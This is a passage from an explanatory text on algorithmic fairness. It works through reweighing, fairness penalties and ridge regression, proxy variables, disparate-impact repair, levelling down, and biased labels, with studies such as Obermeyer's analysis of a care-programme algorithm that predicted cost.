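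Ignoring an informative fact makes the estimates less accurate, so the lender faces what Danks and London call a "forced choice" between a legal bias and a statistical one. They argue that the meaning of "unbiased" is then no longer clear, since the word suggests a goal that nobody can reach. Developers can try restricting where they use the system or inventing a better algorithm. If neither works, they have to decide which bias is least bad, and that depends on their values.

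The choice is hardest when the sensitive fact is a proxy for an unobjectionable one. In Danks and London's example, gender is a proxy for a hard-to-measure trait that affects job performance. Suppose 60 percent of women and 40 percent of men have the trait, and people with it score 80 for performance while others score 50. If there are equal numbers of men and women, an employer who ignores gender will estimate 65 for everyone. An employer who uses gender will estimate 68 for women and 62 for men, which are the correct averages.

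But those averages are wrong about every individual. A man with T should score 80, and using gender lowers his estimate from 65 to 62. The average squared error falls by only 4 percent, from 225 to 216. A stronger correlation would make large errors rarer but bigger. If 95 percent of women and 5 percent of men had T, using gender would reduce the average squared error to about 43, but the few men with T would get an estimate of 51.5, more than 28 points below their true score.

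Danks and London leave open whether the employer may use gender here. The answer depends on why using gender is normally wrong. If it is wrong because gender has no bearing on performance, the correlation with T weakens the objection. If it is wrong because people have a right that employers not judge them by their gender, the man with T can complain however strong the correlation is, and extra accuracy about men in general does not compensate him. The second reason seems closer to why people object to such treatment. An employer who found a way to measure T, perhaps through a trial task, would not have to decide whether to use gender.

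### Does an offset leave the cause in place?

Fazelpour and Danks raise a broader objection. Developers usually make an algorithm fairer by altering its training data or adding a fairness constraint. In using either method, they assume they can reduce a moral bias by introducing a statistical one, instead of diagnosing and addressing the causes of the moral bias. When a bias is deeply entrenched in an organisation or society, Fazelpour and Danks write, the proper response is often to fix the real problem.

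The objection applies to both the clinic and the bank. Adding 10 points does not help members of group B see a doctor, and scoring everyone at 70 percent does not undo the exclusion that made group B less able to repay. Next year the clinic and the bank will need the same corrections. An offset may even make the cause harder to notice, because the figures managers see will look fair. McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for corrections that improve the figures on a college's dashboard while students suffer the same errors or worse ones.

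The health-care example in the earlier paper, which Danks also co-wrote, suggests a reply. An algorithm's decisions can help cause an injustice, so changing them can be a response to it. Suppose group B repays less often because banks have long refused its members credit, which left them without savings or businesses. Lending to them now would address part of the cause. But if they repay less often because employers underpay them, loans won't raise their wages, and those who default may end up worse off. Fazelpour and Danks similarly warn that methods that treat prediction as a one-off event can harm the groups they are supposed to protect.

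The bank also has to decide about today's applicants, whatever happens to wages later. Fazelpour and Danks would rather find ways to use algorithms to reduce injustice than give up on them, since even a biased algorithm can be better than the human practice it replaces. The bank can use an offset while the cause of the gap is being fixed, provided it keeps measuring the gap. Suppose wages rise and group B's repayment rate increases from 60 to 70 percent, while group A's stays at 80. If the bank still adds 10 points for group B and subtracts 10 for group A, it will score group B at 80 and group A at 70, and so treat the group that repays more often as the greater risk.

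## How is an estimator biased on purpose to make its results fairer?

Adding ten points to one group's scores is a crude way to offset a bias. Most published methods build the offset into the way a model learns, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) sorts them by when they intervene. *Pre-processing* methods change the training data. *In-processing* methods change the goal of the learning procedure. *Post-processing* methods adjust the model's predictions or cut-offs without changing the model itself. Programmers mostly use the first two. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) found in-processing in 44.8 percent of the GitHub projects it examined and pre-processing in 37.9 percent.

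Suppose a company has trained 100 people for a job, 50 from group A and 50 from group B, and that 30 from A and 10 from B passed the final exam. The pass rates are therefore 60 percent for A, 20 percent for B and 40 percent overall. The company wants a model that estimates a new applicant's chance of passing. Assume that future applicants will pass at the same rates. The model is then statistically biased if its average estimate is not 60 percent for A or not 20 percent for B.

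### Changing how much each record counts

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe a method called *reweighing*. Every record stays as it is but receives a weight, which tells the learning procedure how much to count it:

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this group and this outcome if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually has both. Half the trainees are from A and 40 percent of all trainees passed, so passes from A would make up 20 percent of the records in the unrelated case. They actually make up 30 percent, so each of those records gets a weight of 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67.

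| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, passed | 30 | 0.67 | 20 |
| A, failed | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| B, passed | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| B, failed | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |

Both groups now have 20 weighted passes out of 50. A model that uses only an applicant's group will estimate 40 percent for everyone, which is 20 points too low for A and 20 points too high for B.

For learning procedures that can't handle weights, Kamiran and Calders draw a new sample in which the number of records from each of the four combinations matches its weighted total. They also describe a more intrusive method, *massaging*, which makes some records false by changing their outcomes, instead of changing how much each record counts. In the example, the company would relabel ten of A's passes as failures and ten of B's failures as passes. To choose them, a separate model first ranks the trainees by their estimated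 chance of passing. The method then relabels the lowest-ranked trainees from A who passed and the highest-ranked trainees from B who failed.

Kamiran and Calders also work out how much such changes must reduce accuracy. If a model were right about every trainee, closing the 40-point gap would require it to be wrong about at least 20 of the 100. Real models' predictions are already uncertain for many people, and changing those predictions reduces accuracy much less. On a set of 48,842 American census records, a decision tree (a model that applies a series of tests to each person's data) predicted high incomes for men more often than for women, by 16.5 percentage points. Resampling that concentrated on borderline cases cut the gap to 3.3 points and lowered accuracy from 86.1 to 84.3 percent. That loss is larger than it looks, since predicting a low income for everyone would be right about 76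 percent of the time.

Equal rates in the weighted records don't guarantee equal predictions, because the weights break the link between group and outcome only in the training data and aren't applied to future applicants. Suppose the company also gives applicants an entrance test. In both groups, 80 percent of those who later pass the exam also pass this test, as do 20 percent of those who later fail the exam. A model trained on the reweighed records will estimate a 73 percent chance for people who pass the test and 14 percent for people who don't. But 28 of the 50 trainees from A passed the test, compared with 16 of the 50 from B. The average estimates are therefore 47 percent for A and 33 percent for B, a gap of 14 points. If the test predicted the exam perfectly, reweighing would leave the entire 40-point gap in place.

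### Penalising the gap

In-processing methods tell the learning procedure to care about something besides accuracy. Let a and b be the company's estimates for the two groups. Ordinary training would minimise the average squared error of the two estimates, and the company adds L times their squared gap:

½[(a − 0.6)² + (b − 0.2)²] + L(a − b)²

L sets how much the company dislikes a gap compared with an error. The best estimates always average 0.4, since moving both up or down together adds error without changing the gap. If g is the gap, then a = 0.4 + g/2 and b = 0.4 − g/2, and the expression becomes:

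(g − 0.4)²/4 + Lg²

It is smallest where its slope, (g − 0.4)/2 + 2Lg, is zero. Solving for g gives:

g = 0.4/(1 + 4L)

With L = 0, the company gets the accurate estimates, 0.6 and 0.2. With L = 0.25, the estimates are 0.5 and 0.3, so the gap is 0.2 and the bias is −0.1 for group A and +0.1 for group B. As L grows, both estimates approach 0.4, the same value that reweighing produced.

The first reductions in the gap add the least error. Halving the gap adds 0.01 to the average squared error and closing it completely adds 0.04, so removing the second half adds three times as much error as removing the first. A developer who reports a large gain in equality for a small loss of accuracy may have closed only part of the gap.

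The penalty can also apply to pairs of people instead of group averages. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) compares pairs of people, one from each group, whose actual outcomes were similar. Its group penalty averages the differences in prediction over all pairs before squaring, so a model can make up for underrating some members of B by overrating others. Its individual penalty squares each difference separately, so the differences can't cancel out. Any model that gives everyone the same number makes both penalties zero, so a strong enough penalty will always lead to such a model, which Berk and colleagues call "perfectly fair but trivial".

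They measured the loss of accuracy, which they call the *price of fairness*, on six data sets. Individual fairness generally reduced accuracy more than group fairness did. They were surprised that letting the model use the protected trait generally did little to reduce the loss. Otherwise, the trade-off varied so much between data sets that they advise against expecting a universal rule.

### The link to ridge regression

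The formula for the gap is the algebra of ridge regression, which shrinks a model's weights towards zero to reduce error. To see this, code membership of A as +½ and membership of B as −½, and write the model as:

estimate = 0.4 + α × code

The coefficient α (alpha) is then the gap between the groups. Ridge regression minimises the total squared error over all 100 trainees plus λα². Its solution divides the sum of each code times its outcome, which is ½ × 30 − ½ × 10 = 10, by the sum of the squared codes, which is 25, plus the penalty:

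α = 10/(25 + λ)

If λ = 100L, this becomes 0.4/(1 + 4L). The company's L of 0.25 corresponds to a ridge penalty of 25, which halves the gap, just as the loan officer's guess halved the weight on ten borrowers' records.

A statistician who wanted only to minimise expected error would set λ to the noise variance divided by the squared true gap. Here that is 0.2/0.4², or 1.25, which shrinks the gap from 0.4 to 0.38. The company's penalty is 20 times as strong, so error reduction can't justify most of it. More data also weakens the statistical reason for shrinking the gap, but not the moral one. With 10,000 trainees instead of 100, the error-minimising penalty would still be 1.25, and its effect on the gap would be negligible. But the company weighs L times the squared gap against *average* error, so L = 0.25 would now correspond to a ridge penalty of 2,500, and the gap would stay at 0.2.

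Scutari, Panero and Proissl (2021), in *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty*, extend the idea to models with many variables. They first predict each of the other variables from the protected trait and keep only the part that the trait can't explain. They then fit the model with the ridge penalty on the trait's coefficient alone. The user limits how much of the variation in the predictions may come from the trait, and the method finds the λ that meets this limit. Tightening the limit leaves the other coefficients unchanged, so a reader can see what the fairness adjustment has done. On six data sets, the method predicted better than two earlier ones at the same level of fairness.

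Scutari and colleagues also found a mistake in the tests of one of those earlier methods. Its developers had used ridge regression in the first step, which is meant to remove the protected trait from the other variables. Because ridge regression underestimates relationships by design, it left some of the trait behind. In an example with only weak correlations, this distorted the fairness measure by up to 16 percent.

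### Leaving a variable out

The simplest proposal is to delete the protected trait from the records. As with the bank's applicants, this closes the gap if the company knows nothing else about the people in them. If the records include other variables, deleting the trait can introduce a different kind of error.

Suppose 40 of the trainees from A and 10 from B live in the north of the city, and the rest live in the south. Where they live makes no difference to the exam, so in both halves of the city members of A pass at 60 percent and members of B at 20 percent. A model trained on both group and address will learn to ignore the address. Once the company removes group membership from the data, the model will predict a pass rate 24 percentage points higher for northerners, because 26 of the 50 northerners passed and only 14 of the 50 southerners did.

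Statisticians call this *omitted-variable bias*. Its size is the effect of the missing variable multiplied by how strongly the remaining variable predicts it. Group membership is worth 40 points, and people from A make up 80 percent of northerners and 20 percent of southerners, a difference of 0.6. The bias is therefore 40 × 0.6 = 24 points.

The address now works as a proxy for group. Group A's average estimate is 47.2 percent and group B's is 32.8 percent, so more than a third of the original 40-point gap has returned. The estimates also vary arbitrarily within each group. Applicants from B get an estimate of 52 percent in the north and 28 percent in the south, although all of them have a 20 percent chance. If the city were completely segregated, the address would reveal the group exactly and the full gap would return.

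Kamiran and Calders tested the effect of deleting the sensitive trait by training a decision tree with and without it on four real data sets. They use the term *redlining effect* for the gap between groups that remains after the deletion. The term comes from redlining, the practice of refusing services to whole neighbourhoods.

| Data set | Gap with the trait | Gap without it |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 11.1 points | 9.3 points |
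| American census income | 16.5 points | 16.7 points |
| Communities and crime | 40.1 points | 38.1 points |
| Dutch census | 34.9 points | 17.9 points |

Deleting the trait halved the gap in the Dutch data but barely changed it in the American census data. Developers can also delete the variables most closely correlated with the trait, but those may carry information that nobody objects to using. On the census data, nearly all of Kamiran and Calders's other methods gave a better combination of accuracy and equality.

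Keeping the trait during training often works better. The company's model will then give the address its true weight of zero, and the company can remove the group's own effect afterwards by entering the same trait value for every applicant. Everyone then gets 40 percent, wherever they live. Kamiran and Calders similarly use the trait only to prepare the training data and withhold it when the model makes predictions. Deletion has one practical advantage, which is that a company can do it without checking which group anyone belongs to, while the other methods need that information, at least for the people in the training records.

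### Repairing the inputs

Another way to handle proxies is to alter them until they no longer reveal the group. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) "repair" a prediction's inputs and leave the outcomes unchanged. Their method ranks people within their own group, then gives people of equal rank the same value, halfway between the two groups' original values at that rank.

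In their invented example, women average 550 on a test with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. After the repair, both groups average 475 with a standard deviation of 75. A man who scored 500 and a woman who scored 750 now both have 625, because each was two standard deviations above their group's average. The order within each group doesn't change. A partial repair moves each score only part of the way, so a half repair would give the man 562.5 and the woman 687.5.

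Feldman and colleagues compare this to the Texas rule that admits the top ten percent of every high school class to the state university. Admission under that rule also depends on people's rank among their peers, and the rule uses the school, which correlates with race, instead of race itself. Whether the comparison supports the method depends on what the score means. If 750 and 500 reflect unequal schooling and equal ability, the repaired scores may be the better guide. If the job requires exactly what the test measures, the repair hides a real difference, and the model will overestimate the man and underestimate the woman.

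They also offer a way to check whether a data set needs repair. American regulators use an "80 percent rule", which treats a selection process as suspect if it picks members of one group at less than 80 percent of the rate for another. Suppose a model breaks the rule by selecting 20 percent of group B and more than 25 percent of group A. Anyone could then guess people's groups by assigning those selected to A and the rest to B. The guesses would be wrong for 20 percent of B and less than 75 percent of A, so the average of the two error rates would be below 47.5 percent. If even the best possible guesser, using all the facts in the data set, has an average error rate above 47.5 percent, no model that selects 20 percent of B can break the rule.

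The check tests all the variables together, but the repair adjusts them one at a time. Suppose people in group A who do well on a written test also do well on a practical one, while people in group B who do well on one do badly on the other. After the repair, each test's scores would look the same in both groups, but the pair of scores would still reveal which group a person belongs to. A developer should therefore run the check again after the repair.

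### Paying insurers for patients they would rather avoid

One of the most informative tests of these methods on real records concerns payments to health insurers. In many American insurance markets, regulators adjust what each insurer receives according to how sick its customers are, using a formula that predicts each person's spending from age, sex and diagnoses. If the formula predicts too little for some group, insurers lose money on its members. There is evidence that insurers respond by designing plans to deter them, for example by changing which drugs and providers the plans cover.

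Zink and Rose (2019), in *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending*, studied people with mental health or substance use disorders. They took a random sample of 100,000 adults from a database of private insurance claims that the federal government had used to develop a payment formula, and predicted spending in 2016 from age, sex and 62 categories of illness recorded in 2015. People diagnosed with one of these disorders made up 13.8 percent of the sample and spent an average of $11,520 a year, compared with $5,880 for everyone else. The standard illness categories would have identified only 2.6 percent of the sample as having such a disorder, which presumably helps explain why formulas underestimate the group's costs.

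Zink and Rose wanted the group's average *error* to be close to zero. Equal predictions would be the wrong aim, because the group really does cost more. They compared ordinary regression with five other methods. The first requires the group's average prediction to equal its average spending, and the second takes a point between that result and the ordinary one. The third limits the covariance between group membership and prediction error, which measures how far the two move together. The fourth penalizes the squared difference in average error between the group and everyone else, and the fifth penalizes the group's underpayment. The table gives the best version of each, with fit measured as the share of the variation in spending that the formula explains.

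| Method | Underpayment per person in the group | Overpayment per other person | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | $1,872 | $293 | 12.9% |
| Penalty on difference in errors | $1,208 | $188 | 12.8% |
| Halfway constraint | $411 | $62 | 12.6% |
| Penalty on underpayment | $232 | $34 | 12.5% |
| Equal-average constraint | $46 | $4 | 12.4% |
| Covariance constraint | $46 | $4 | 12.4% |

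The two strictest methods removed 98 percent of the underpayment and reduced fit by half a percentage point. The constraint makes the formula less biased about the group as a whole but introduces bias in what it pays for particular illnesses. The formula has no variable that identifies everyone in the group, so to raise the group's average it has to pay more for the related diagnoses it does include. The amount it added for schizophrenia rose by 180 percent. Insurers may then be overpaid for some patients with schizophrenia and still underpaid for people with disorders that the formula doesn't record. Zink and Rose warn that payments that don't reflect costs can also distort insurers' incentives.

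The penalty on underpayment needs careful tuning. Because it isn't squared, overpaying the group can keep lowering it. When Zink and Rose tripled the penalty from its best setting, the formula overpaid the group by a large amount and its fit fell to 9 percent.

Their simulations used formulas that had the wrong form or lacked relevant variables, as real formulas do. The two methods that had done best on the insurance data often did badly. In one set of samples of 1,000 people, ordinary regression explained 56 percent of the variation, and the equal-average constraint did worse than predicting the same amount for everyone. A regression with a mild penalty on underpayment still explained 54 percent but closed only about a seventh of the group's shortfall. The insurance result is therefore good evidence that a large correction can reduce the fit only slightly, but not that it usually will.

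### Is there a best method?

Recent comparisons differ on which approach best balances accuracy and fairness. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* reports that in-processing typically does, because the model pursues both at once, while pre-processing works with any kind of model but often gives no strong guarantee about how much accuracy will be lost. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025), however, reports that its pre-processing method, which tunes correlations in the training data, beat the leading alternatives on both accuracy and fairness. Researchers who test their own methods can choose favourable conditions to some extent, and until recently pre-processing lacked standard tests. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) introduces a shared framework, FairPrep, to supply them.

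Part of the disagreement arises because the tests define success differently. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025), which uses an evolutionary search to choose the weights that Kamiran and Calders would calculate, states in its subtitle that effectiveness "depends on the fairness objective". In the trainee example, a model that predicted every exam result correctly would have error rates of zero in both groups but a 40-point gap in predicted passes. A method that aims for equal error rates would leave that model unchanged, while one that aims for equal pass rates would have to make it predict 20 people's results incorrectly.

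The most useful comparisons test methods from every stage under the same conditions. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) does this with eight established methods and an uncorrected model. The uncorrected model matters because a correction can do harm, as McConvey and colleagues found when one of theirs widened the gap at the Ontario college. A developer can't safely choose a method by its average performance and has to test it on the records and fairness norm it will be used with.

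### Equality that helps nobody

Reweighing and the penalty both raise the estimate for group B and lower the one for group A. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) objects that lowering A's estimate is often unnecessary to raise B's. The paper calls this *levelling down*, a term from political philosophy for reaching equality by making the better-off worse off without benefiting anyone else.

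Their example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. The hospital can first move the Black patients about whom the system is least certain from low to high risk. More of them will have unnecessary scans, but the system will miss fewer cancers. At some point, further changes would create too many false alarms. If the rates of missed cancer are still unequal then, the hospital can close the rest of the gap only by moving some white patients from high to low risk. More white patients then have undetected cancer, and no Black patient is better off.

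This can happen without anyone intending it. A rule that two rates must be equal doesn't specify what they should equal, so the software picks the most accurate of the permitted answers. Changing doubtful predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some. Raising the worse-off group's rate all the way to the other group's would mean overriding predictions that are less doubtful, which would reduce accuracy more.

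The same choice arises with the trainees:

| | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | 60% | 20% | 0 |
| Equal estimates | 40% | 40% | 0.04 |
| Floor of 40 percent | 60% | 40% | 0.02 |
| B raised to A's level | 60% | 60% | 0.08 |

If the company requires equal estimates, the solution that adds the least error takes 20 points from A. If it requires only that no group's estimate fall below 40 percent, B gets the same estimate as under equality, A loses nothing, and the added error is half as large. Mittelstadt and colleagues call such a floor a *minimum rate constraint*. On the Adult census data, they used one to raise the rate at which the model gave women a favourable prediction to the level that ordinary equality would have produced. The men's rate did not fall, and the model was more accurate overall than under equality. Raising the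 women's rate to the men's original level reduced accuracy more.

Fairness methods sometimes level down by making some people worse off and nobody better, but the effect can be milder. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran two popular fairness toolkits, including a version of reweighing, the methods raised one group's rate and lowered the other's. They accept that the disadvantaged group gains in the standard case, but object that the other group's loss was avoidable. In image recognition, the results were harsher: they report that Zietlow and colleagues found most fairness methods had lowered the share of true cases detected in *every* group. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) cites another study, of image and language models, in which the methods harmed the best-off group without benefiting the worst-off. Developers can easily miss such harm because they usually report only the gap between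 groups, which doesn't show which group's results changed.

The best reply to the objection is that some benefits are scarce. Kamiran and Calders assume that the total number of favourable predictions should stay about the same, because a bank can give only so many loans and a university has only so many places. If the company can train 40 people, it can't take more from B without taking fewer from A. The floor of 40 percent hides this problem, because the estimates now average 50 percent when only 40 percent of applicants will pass. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that removing an advantage can be fair when people compete for the same thing, and give college sports budgets as an example. Diagnosis is different, because diagnosing one patient correctly doesn't use up another patient's correct diagnosis. The follow-up scans may be scarce, but a hospital can sometimes buy more.

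One could also hold that equality is valuable in itself, even when it benefits nobody. Philosophers test this view by imagining a lifeboat that will sink unless one of its three passengers goes overboard. If only equality mattered, it would be better for all three to drown. Most egalitarians avoid that conclusion by also valuing people's welfare, so they can object to missed cancers as strongly as anyone.

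Levelling down can also be a tactic. When opponents sued to stop Benton County, Oregon, from issuing marriage licences to same-sex couples, the county stopped issuing any until the law was settled. Many gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. In Jackson, Mississippi, the city closed its public swimming pools rather than let Black and white residents share them. Both places treated everyone equally by withdrawing a benefit, but for opposite purposes. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could hold back a model's performance for the favoured group to keep a company from selling it until it works for everyone. They would have to do so openly, however, since a toolkit that lowers one group's rate as a by-product puts no pressure on anyone.

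The proposal to level up also has a weakness, because a prediction treated as favourable can harm the person it is about. A high-risk label can lead to needless surgery, and an applicant admitted with a 20 percent chance of passing may spend a year on a course and fail. Minimum rates only help if the company has correctly identified which errors hurt people, and a minimum rate that is right for one use may be harmful in another.

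A limit on errors avoids some of these difficulties. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) describes *bounded group loss*, which minimises the overall error while keeping every group's error within a cap. With accurate estimates, the average squared error for individual trainees is 0.24 in group A and 0.16 in group B, because outcomes near fifty-fifty are harder to predict. To make these errors equal without learning more about A, the company would have to make its estimate for B less accurate, for instance by raising it from 20 to 48 percent. A cap of 0.24 would allow the company to keep both estimates, but the 40-point gap between them would remain. The method would therefore suit a hospital that wants reliable diagnoses for everyone better than a company that thinks the gap itself is unjust.

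## If the data are wrong, is the correction a bias at all?

The trade-off between fairness and accuracy in the trainee example assumes that the exam results were right, with 30 passes among the 50 trainees from group A and 10 among the 50 from group B. But suppose 30 people in group B had learned the job, and the examiners wrongly failed 20 of them. A model that correctly identified which trainees had learned the job would disagree with the records on those 20 people, so it would be 80 percent accurate and biased in favour of group B when scored against the records. It would still be perfectly accurate about who can do the job, while a model that matched the records would be right about only 80 percent of the trainees.

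So a model can be biased relative to its label and still be right about what the label is meant to measure. Developers usually have only the label to test against, so a real improvement will look to them like a loss of accuracy.

### A care programme that predicted cost

The leading example comes from American hospitals. Many run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and other help. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to decide who should get them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a widely used product at a large academic hospital. They had risk scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, along with the patients' later bills, diagnoses and test results. The hospital automatically identified patients with the top 3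 percent of scores for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

The software did not use race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, that cost averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 26.3 percent more active chronic conditions than white patients (4.8 versus 3.8). At any given score, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

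Both findings hold because hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles that come with poverty, such as transport and childcare, and to relationships between Black patients and their doctors. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when researchers assigned them a Black doctor. An accurate prediction of cost will therefore understate how ill Black patients are.

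To test the effect of the label, the researchers trained three models on the same records, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest. Avoidable costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
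| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. A hospital that judged the models by illness would see a clear improvement, but one that judged them by cost would think the new model was worse, because the patients it selects account for 12.1 percent of spending instead of 16.5 percent.

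The paper's abstract gives a larger rise, from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, but that figure comes from a simulation, not from changing the label. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swap relies on patients' actual health in the year to be predicted, which no model has, and it never brings in sick white patients from below the cut-off. The simulation is therefore a poor forecast of what a corrected model would do, though it measures the disparity well.

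Doctors corrected little of the difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. The figure would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, and 26.9 percent if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. The new model had no fairness constraint and still did not use race as an input.

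The product was UnitedHealth Group's Impact Pro. In October 2019 New York's health and financial regulators told the company to show that the software did not discriminate or to stop using it, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). UnitedHealth replied that the research had confirmed that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That was true, but hospitals were using the model to decide who needed help. The company and the regulators were applying different standards, much as the two sides did in the COMPAS dispute. Here, though, the programme's purpose gives a reason to prefer the regulators' standard. If hospitals had wanted the scores only to set a budget, UnitedHealth would have had the better argument, and a model trained on the combined label would have been biased.

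Later work has tried to make such mismatches easier to find. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) tells organisations to ask, before measuring any bias, what information an ideal algorithm would provide. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* uses the health-cost records to test a method for choosing the least biased label. The method needed a sample of only 1,024 patients, 3 percent of the data, but it can only choose among outcomes already recorded.

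### Recovering the right answer from wrong records

Obermeyer and colleagues could compare cost with illness because the hospital had recorded both. A developer who has only the faulty label cannot make that comparison. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that a fairness constraint can sometimes lead a learning procedure to the model that is most accurate on unbiased data, even if the procedure is trained only on biased data.

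They assume that group A's records are sound. In group B, some people are missing from the records, and some qualified people are labelled "unqualified". The best possible rule, given the facts available, selects the same share of each group and makes random mistakes at the same rate in each. They recommend a constraint called *equal opportunity*, which requires a rule to select the same share of qualified people in both groups. The developer has to check this on the faulty records, so "qualified" there means "recorded as qualified".

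Suppose there are 600 people in group A and 200 in group B. The best rule selects half of each group and is right 80 percent of the time, so 80 of the 100 people it selects from B are qualified. If the examiners fail 60 percent of the qualified people in B, the records will show only 32 passes and 68 failures among those 100. A procedure that only minimises errors on the records will reject all 100, because that seems to reduce the errors from 68 to 32.

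Under equal opportunity, the procedure can reject everyone in B only if it also rejects everyone in A. The best rule selects 300 people from A, of whom 240 passed and 60 failed, according to the records. Rejecting them all would increase errors in A by 180, while rejecting everyone in B would reduce errors there by only 36.

The best rule also passes the fairness check. It selects 80 of the 100 people in B who are actually qualified. Because the examiners fail qualified people at random, it also selects 32 of the 40 they pass. Both rates are 80 percent, as in group A.

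In general, let r be group B's share of the population, η (eta) the best rule's error rate, and ν (nu) the share of qualified people in B with the wrong label. Let b₊ and b₋ be the shares of B's qualified and unqualified people who remain in the records. The constrained procedure finds the best rule if:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)b₊ − ηb₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)b₋ − η(1 − 2ν)b₊] > 0

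The first condition ensures that rejecting everyone looks worse on the records than using the best rule, and the second does the same for accepting everyone. In the example, the left side of the first condition is 0.36, which is the net increase of 144 errors divided by the 400 people the best rule selects.

If B is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule errs less than a third of the time, both conditions hold unless all of B's people are missing or mislabelled. They may not hold when B is larger. Suppose the groups are equal in size, the best rule errs 30 percent of the time, and the examiners fail 90 percent of the qualified people in B. The procedure will then reject everyone in both groups.

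Similar-looking constraints do worse. Equal error rates, which also requires equal false positive rates, stops working as soon as labels are wrong, because qualified people whom the examiners failed look like false positives. Equal selection rates stops working when qualified people are missing. If half of B is qualified but half of those people are absent from the records, a perfect rule will select only a third of the people who remain. (Blum and Stangl say that this constraint is also inadequate when the only fault is wrong labels. But changing labels doesn't change whom a rule selects, so the best rule would still satisfy the constraint in that case.)

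Reweighing B's records to match A's base rate can correct for missing people or for wrong labels, but not reliably for both. Suppose B has 30 qualified and 90 unqualified people, but two thirds of the unqualified are missing from the records and half of the qualified are wrongly labeled as failures. The records then contain 15 passes and 45 failures. The pass rate is one quarter, which is the correct base rate, so reweighing seems unnecessary.

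The theorem assumes unlimited data and errors that fall at random within group B. The second assumption does not hold if examiners mostly fail qualified people with foreign accents and accent is also related to whom the rule selects. More importantly, the theorem assumes that both groups have the same true base rate. If fewer people in B are qualified, the best rule will generally not satisfy equal opportunity, so the constraint will rule it out. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any distribution of data and any family of models, but only if the most accurate model in the family is already fair and "robust", and the corruption stays within certain limits.

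### Is the trade-off a myth?

Some researchers have concluded that the conflict between fairness and accuracy is an illusion. In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) point out that researchers in their field are inconsistent when they design a method because they think the labels are biased, then measure its accuracy against the same labels. Wick and colleagues ran experiments in which they controlled the bias and knew the correct labels. When they scored models against those correct labels, the conflict disappeared, and fairness and accuracy sometimes improved together.

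In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020) prove that for any biased data set, there are ideal distributions of people for which a single model is both fair and as accurate as possible. But the people the model will serve may not be distributed that way. Developers may find the paper's analysis of when collecting new information about people can reduce the trade-off in the real population more useful.

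These results are good reasons to distrust any estimate of how much accuracy is lost to fairness if it was measured on doubtful labels, but they don't show that fairness never reduces accuracy. People with mental health disorders do cost insurers more, so a formula that predicted equal spending for everyone would be wrong even with perfect records. The trade-off is real when the gap is a fact about people and the constraint requires the model to ignore it, but not when the gap is an error in the label.

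A faulty label can also reverse the usual advice to give a model as much information as possible. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) consider two people with the same number of arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. But heavy policing also makes another arrest more likely. A model that predicts arrests from past arrests and neighbourhood will therefore rate that person as the greater risk, even though they are less likely than the other person to commit a crime.

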